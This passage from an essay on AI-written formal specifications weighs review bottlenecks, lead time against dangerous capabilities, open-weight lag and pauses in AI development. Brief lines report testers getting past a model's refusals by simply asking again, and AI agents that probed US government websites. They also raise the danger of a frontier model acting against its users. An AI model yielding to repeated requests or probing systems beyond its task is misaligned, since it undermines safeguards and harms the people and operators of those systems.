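The method of combining people's preferences can matter more than anything the engineers do. Suppose ten people each state the highest yearly chance of a serious leak they would accept from the plant. Six say 1 in 10,000, three say 1 in 100,000, and one, who lives next to the plant, says 1 in 1,000,000.

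| Rule for combining the answers | Limit in the specification |
|---|---|
| The middle answer (median) | 1 in 10,000 |
| The average | about 1 in 16,000 |
| The strictest answer | 1 in 1,000,000 |

The strictest limit is one hundredth of the median, and a verifier could enforce either. Discussion might narrow the gap, for instance if the six learned that a much safer valve was cheap. An AI model could help by explaining what each limit would cost. But people may accept the first figure the model proposes, just as Siu's participants tended to approve whatever specification they were shown. It would be wise to ask people for their own figures before showing them any.

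The plant's regulator must also be able to rely on the result. Ammann notes that someone who didn't produce a proof needs good reason to believe that the proof is about the system in question. The regulator can easily rerun the proof checker, but would still have to review the specification and find out who chose the limit.

### Does review set the pace?

Whether reviewing is easier than writing depends on the task. Reviewing a translation into formal language clearly can be easier, because a tool can turn the formula into examples that a person accepts or rejects. Reviewing a model can be easier when there are records to compare with its predictions, but there may be no records of the dangerous cases. A reviewer can easily confirm that each hazard on a list is a real danger, but checking that nothing is missing takes the same breadth of knowledge as writing the list. Choosing an acceptable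 level of risk can't be reduced to review, because anyone who approves a proposed limit is making that choice.

*The Specification Spectrum* suggests another reason review may be slow. Programmers who write code by hand work out a specification in their heads as they go. A reviewer who receives a finished specification from an AI has to build that understanding from the text instead.

In the invented example of a specification that takes 1,000 hours by hand, validation took 200 hours and choosing acceptable risk took 50. If AI did everything else instantly, a team working 2,000 hours a year could finish eight specifications a year. Tools that halved the validation time would raise that to about 13. In both cases, the reviewers' effort limits how many new specifications the team can finish.

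Reviewing a revised specification could be faster than reviewing a new one. A tool like Roy and Huang's could find behaviour that the old version allows and the new one forbids, or the reverse, and the reviewer would judge only those differences. This should work for small formulas, but Lahiri lists specifying changes to existing software as an open problem. Comparing versions also helps less when the world model changes. If the insulin pump gets a new glucose sensor, the nurse's earlier approvals may no longer apply.

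Review limits how quickly AI-written specifications are put to use only if people insist on it. Lahiri describes programmers who already accept AI-written code with little or no review, and a company in a hurry could treat specifications the same way. A team can test whether reviewers are checking by planting known errors in a specification. If the team plants ten errors and the reviewers find seven, they are catching about 70%. If they also find 14 genuine errors, there were probably about 20, so about six remain. The estimate covers only the kinds of error that the team thought to plant.

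## Can verification tools be ready before the capabilities they guard against?

Reviewing, testing and installing a specification all take time, and AI companies release stronger models in the meantime. Differential technology development is the attempt to change the order in which technologies arrive. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022) propose it in *Differential technology development* as a way to reduce a particular risk, for instance by funding protective technologies early and delaying dangerous ones. Nielsen (2024) traces the term to a 2002 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom.

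The approach requires that people can foresee what a technology will do and influence its timing. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. Sandberg, a co-author, gives an example in *Differential Technology Development* that seems to meet both conditions. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all current encryption, so the US National Security Agency, Google and others are racing to put resistant encryption in place first.

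Quantum-resistant encryption runs on ordinary computers, so its designers don't have to wait for a quantum computer. Specification tools may have to wait for the capabilities they guard against. Sandberg points out that a technology can't arrive before the ones it depends on, as telescopes had to wait for clear glass. If adequate specifications need a general AI model, they can't be ready before that model exists, and it may be the very model they are meant to make safe.

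### Lead time

The lead time is the interval by which a protective tool is in use before the capability it protects against:

lead = T_danger − (T_spec + L)

T_danger is the date when the dangerous capability arrives, T_spec is the date when AI can write adequate specifications, and L is the delay from then until the specifications are in use. A negative lead means the specifications come into use after the dangerous capability arrives.

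Suppose one new model brings both abilities, so that T_danger and T_spec are the same day. The lead is then −L. The table gives invented figures for L, first if all the work starts that day and then if people have prepared in advance.

| Work before a specification is in use | Started on the day | Prepared in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Building the language and the proof checker | 6 months | 0 |
| Building libraries of world models | 6 months | 1 month |
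| Training reviewers | 4 months | 0 |
| Writing and reviewing the specification | 3 months | 3 months |
| Approval and installation | 5 months | 2 months |
| Total delay (L) | 24 months | 6 months |

Preparation shortens the delay L, which moves the lead from −24 months to −6, but it can never make the lead positive because a delay can't be negative. A positive lead requires T_spec to come before T_danger by more than L, either because writing specifications is easier or because someone holds back the dangerous capability.

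Being six months late is still much better than being two years late. If each unprotected month carries a 2% chance of a serious attack (also an invented figure), the chance of at least one is about 38% over 24 months and 11% over six. The original version of *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink et al., 2022) similarly finds that the approach can be useful even late in the spread of a harmful technology. This is less reassuring when the harm would be irreversible.

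A late response doesn't always leave people unprotected. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) compares the time between major capability changes with the time needed to respond, and notes that existing restrictions may already cover the new behaviour. For example, a rule on following distance still applies when a car's planning software improves.

The comparison matters more if the frontier reading is right and each generation of models needs new specifications. Suppose a new generation arrives every four months and one team needs six months to respond to each in turn. Its first response is six months late, its second eight and its tenth 24, so the team falls further behind even if it prepared well for the first generation.

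### How fast a frontier ability spreads

T_danger also depends on who has the capability. A company can monitor the users of a model on its own servers and cut them off, but it cannot do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download. For misuse by the public, a reasonable T_danger is therefore the date when open-weight models gain the capability.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated in May 2026 that open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best models overall. For each day from January 1 to May 28, its researchers took the best open-weight model available and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind wasn't significantly better on Epoch's capability index. The average lag rises to six months if the open-weight model has to score strictly higher than the earlier model. The true gap may be larger, because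 open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests and the leading companies don't always release their best models.

Other measurements range from three months to nine:

- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, using METR's data on how long a task models can complete. At that lag, when closed models can handle a 12-hour task, open-weight ones can handle about seven hours.
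- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 177 for Amazon Ergo on December 3.
- Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat* reported in November 2026 that the gap could grow to nine months. Chinese laboratories make many of the open-weight models, and they were losing access to rented chips and to distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one.

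The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026) reports that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyberattack tasks, down from six to ten through most of 2025. In the institute's own tests, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.2, matched a closed model from four months earlier on short tasks. On a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one released almost seven months earlier. The testers got past one open-weight model's occasional refusals just by asking again.

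AISI describes this gap as preparation time for defenders who can use the closed models. The next table gives the lead in months and shows how much it helps them.

| Delay (L) | Danger begins with the frontier model | Danger begins 4 months later | Danger begins 9 months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | −24 | −20 | −15 |
| 12 months | −12 | −8 | −3 |
| 6 months | −6 | −2 | +3 |
| 3 months | −3 | +1 | +6 |

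With Epoch's figure of four months, even the well-prepared team from the earlier example is two months late. The right-hand columns are also optimistic, because they assume the companies' safeguards hold and nobody steals a model. If the danger is that the frontier model itself will act against its users, the first column applies.

The gap doesn't help some defenders. A water company may have a rule against sending plans of its control system to an outside AI company, so it needs a model that runs on its own computers. It then gets a model that can write good specifications on the same day that attackers get one that can hack well, and its lead is back to −L.

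### Building languages, checkers and libraries early

Most of the saving in the first table came from work that doesn't need strong AI. People can already design a specification language, write a proof checker of a few hundred lines and build a library covering pumps and transformers. ARIA dropped its plan to fine-tune specialised models and now puts most of its effort into such tools.

This kind of work meets several of Sandberg's conditions for success. It improves a technical core that already exists, and it doesn't need everybody's agreement. One willing funder is enough to get a protective action done, just as one mistaken actor is enough to cause harm through a dangerous one.

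Tools can shorten only part of L. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with locks that required a code. Sandberg notes that the armed forces resented the locks and for many years lagged far behind in using them properly. Operators who resent a verifier that keeps rejecting their plans could cause similar delays. Involving operators while the tools are still changing would help, and people can do this before strong AI arrives.

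### Writing specifications by hand for a few domains

For some systems, T_spec has already passed. Engineers specified aircraft collision warnings, railway interlocking and the seL4 operating-system core without help from language models. Only the labour remains, so L is long, but the work can start now. If people need 33 months to write, prove and install a specification by hand, and the dangerous capability arrives in 36 months (both figures are invented), the lead is three months. Starting the manual work now can therefore produce a positive lead, which the tool-building in the previous section can't do by itself.

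*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) is pessimistic about relying on defensive technologies because they would have to work in every relevant domain. An attacker who can't get into the electricity grid may try the water supply. The paper accepts that speeding up defences could avoid some risks, and hand-written specifications can't claim to do more than that.

The choice of domains therefore matters a great deal. Good candidates are those where an accident or attack would do the most harm, where the rules change slowly, and where many sites can share one specification. Railway interlocking meets the last two conditions. Omohundro's list of permitted DNA sequences would be another good candidate, because experts can begin compiling it now. But it depends on every synthesiser manufacturer using it, and Sandberg expects benchtop machines to need new kinds of control.

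### Dangers that need more than specification writing

The lead is also positive if the dangerous act is much harder than writing the specification against it. Physical requirements could make the act harder, since releasing an engineered virus takes materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice from an AI. Sandberg surveyed past bans and found that control works best when a technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure, as nuclear weapons do. Such requirements delay the dangerous act after the model arrives. However, he expects AI and laboratory automation to put dangerous biology within reach of many more people, so the delay may be shorter for biology than it used to be.

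Software attacks have no such requirement, and the ability to carry them out seems to be arriving before the tools to guard against them. AISI found that GPT-5.5 was one of two models released in April 2026 that showed some of the largest jumps in cyber capability since its testing began. The same model did badly at rating road hazards in tests by Wu and colleagues, so a model can become much better at attacking computers without being good at judging physical hazards. If adequate specifications for physical systems arrived a year after dangerous hacking, a further delay of six months would put verification of those systems 18 months behind the threat.

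The comparison is rough, since rating a car's hazards differs from specifying a network program, and general models may be much better at writing the specification. Long attacks may also be harder than AISI's short tasks suggest. GLM-5.2 lagged further behind on the 32-step attack, although AISI considers that result weaker evidence because it has fewer tests of this kind. AISI also can't tell whether a model that stalls lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan.

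### Slowing release or training

The benefit of pausing AI development depends on when the pause happens. If all companies stop training for 12 months at a point when no model can write adequate specifications or has the dangerous capability, both capabilities arrive 12 months later and the lead stays the same. Such a pause is useful only if people spend it shortening L, for instance by building libraries and training reviewers.

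*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models this choice mathematically. In the model, a month's pause is more valuable the faster safety knowledge grows during it. The paper also considers a 12-month pause in which safety research achieves nothing.

A pause between T_spec and T_danger adds one month of lead for each month it lasts. There may be no time between the two if the same model brings both abilities, but a company can create a gap by giving defenders access to the model before the public. If a hospital supplier gets access six months before anyone else and needs six months to put a verified component into use, its lead against attacks using that model is zero months instead of −6.

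Withholding a model stops helping once an open-weight model reaches the same level. Holding it back might delay that point, because people outside the company can't distil a model they can't query. Tom's Hardware reports that several leading Chinese laboratories deny owing their progress to distillation. If they are right, the delay would be small.

Another reason to hold back release comes from *Technology Speed Limits* (2026), an economic model of how fast to scale up a risky technology. In the model, the chance of fixing the technology's harms falls, or at best stays the same, as its use grows. It is easier to change how grid operators use AI when ten of them use it than when a thousand do.

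Calls for slower progress became much more prominent in 2026. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for other companies. The news agency ANI reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed about pacing and promised to match Anthropic's commitment.

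OpenAI also paused the training of its latest models that month, after its agents probed US government websites, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls and outside auditors, and Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI. By early October, companies had shown that they would sometimes pause for their own safety reasons, but they had no binding agreement on how fast to proceed. A pause by one company delays the dangers from its own models but not those from its competitors' models.

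### When the tools speed up the danger

Verification tools may bring T_danger closer. ARIA will release its toolkit as open source, and Dalrymple expects frontier companies to train on it and so improve their models' formal reasoning. He told ARIA that this is a win-win, because the tools become more valuable as models get better at proving things.

Better formal reasoning might also make a model better at planning, programming and finding flaws in other people's software. The table shows how this could affect the verification tools' lead, using invented dates in months from now.

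| Case | T_danger | T_spec | L | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No toolkit | 36 | 36 | 24 | −24 |
| Toolkit with no side effect | 36 | 36 | 6 | −6 |
| Toolkit brings both abilities 4 months closer | 32 | 32 | 6 | −6 |
| Toolkit brings danger 4 months closer, specifications 1 month | 32 | 35 | 6 | −9 |
| Hand-written specification, no side effect | 36 | 0 | 33 | +3 |
| Hand-written specification, danger 4 months closer | 32 | 0 | 33 | −1 |

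If the toolkit speeds up both abilities equally, the lead doesn't change. The fourth row is more worrying and also quite plausible, because a proof checker can't reward a good list of hazards. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) similarly suggests that progress may be uneven as AI does more of the research, because safety is harder to measure than capabilities and so may be harder to accelerate.

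Even in that row, the toolkit cuts the lag from 24 months to 9. But people relying on hand-written specifications go from a three-month lead to a one-month lag. Anyone counting on calendar time, such as a regulator drafting rules, also loses four months.

Nobody has measured the effect, but it is probably smaller than four months, because AI companies already train models with proof checkers such as Lean and would continue without ARIA. The toolkit adds more varied problems that are closer to real engineering. ARIA could keep those problems private, but that would also keep them from the utilities and small suppliers that need the tools most.

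A more immediate side effect is that a failed proof can reveal a bug. An engineer trying to prove that a server rejects forged messages may find one that it accepts, and so may an attacker who runs the same tool on the server's published code. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* notes that AI systems that find vulnerabilities can likewise strengthen both attack and defence.

### The case for securing software first

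The same danger is a reason to begin with software. Attackers and defenders can both use a bug they find, and attackers need only one. A proof that a program has no bugs of a certain kind helps only the defender, and it still protects the program when attackers get better models, provided the specification and its assumptions are right.

Two terms of the formula are also favorable for software. Its specifications can be very short, like those for zlib and for ARIA's example of a private network, so T_spec is early or already past. L can be short too, because, as Dalrymple notes, feedback is much faster in information technology than elsewhere. With ARIA's eight-week cycles, a team could complete two components within Epoch's four-month lag, and eight teams would complete 16 if every component withstood attack.

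Dalrymple's leading candidate in late 2025 was a verified firewall for connections between two points on the open internet. Power grids, water systems and air traffic control once ran many of these connections over dedicated wires, and moving them to the internet exposed them to attack. He thinks AI may now speed up the kind of verification that DARPA funded and lower its cost. Such a firewall could protect the old equipment behind it without anyone having to write a specification for that equipment.

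Secure software would also support the other ways of gaining time. Withholding a dangerous model works only while nobody steals it, so the computers that store its parameters are an obvious early target for verification. A biosafety board's list of permitted DNA sequences is useless if an attacker can change it.

The weak point is the number of old systems. Sixteen new components are very few for a country full of pumping stations, hospitals and factories, and each protects only the places that install it. Programs that update themselves over the internet could receive a verified replacement within days. A controller in a remote pumping station may need a visit from an engineer, and perhaps a shutdown, so work on those controllers has to start earlier even if their proofs are no harder.
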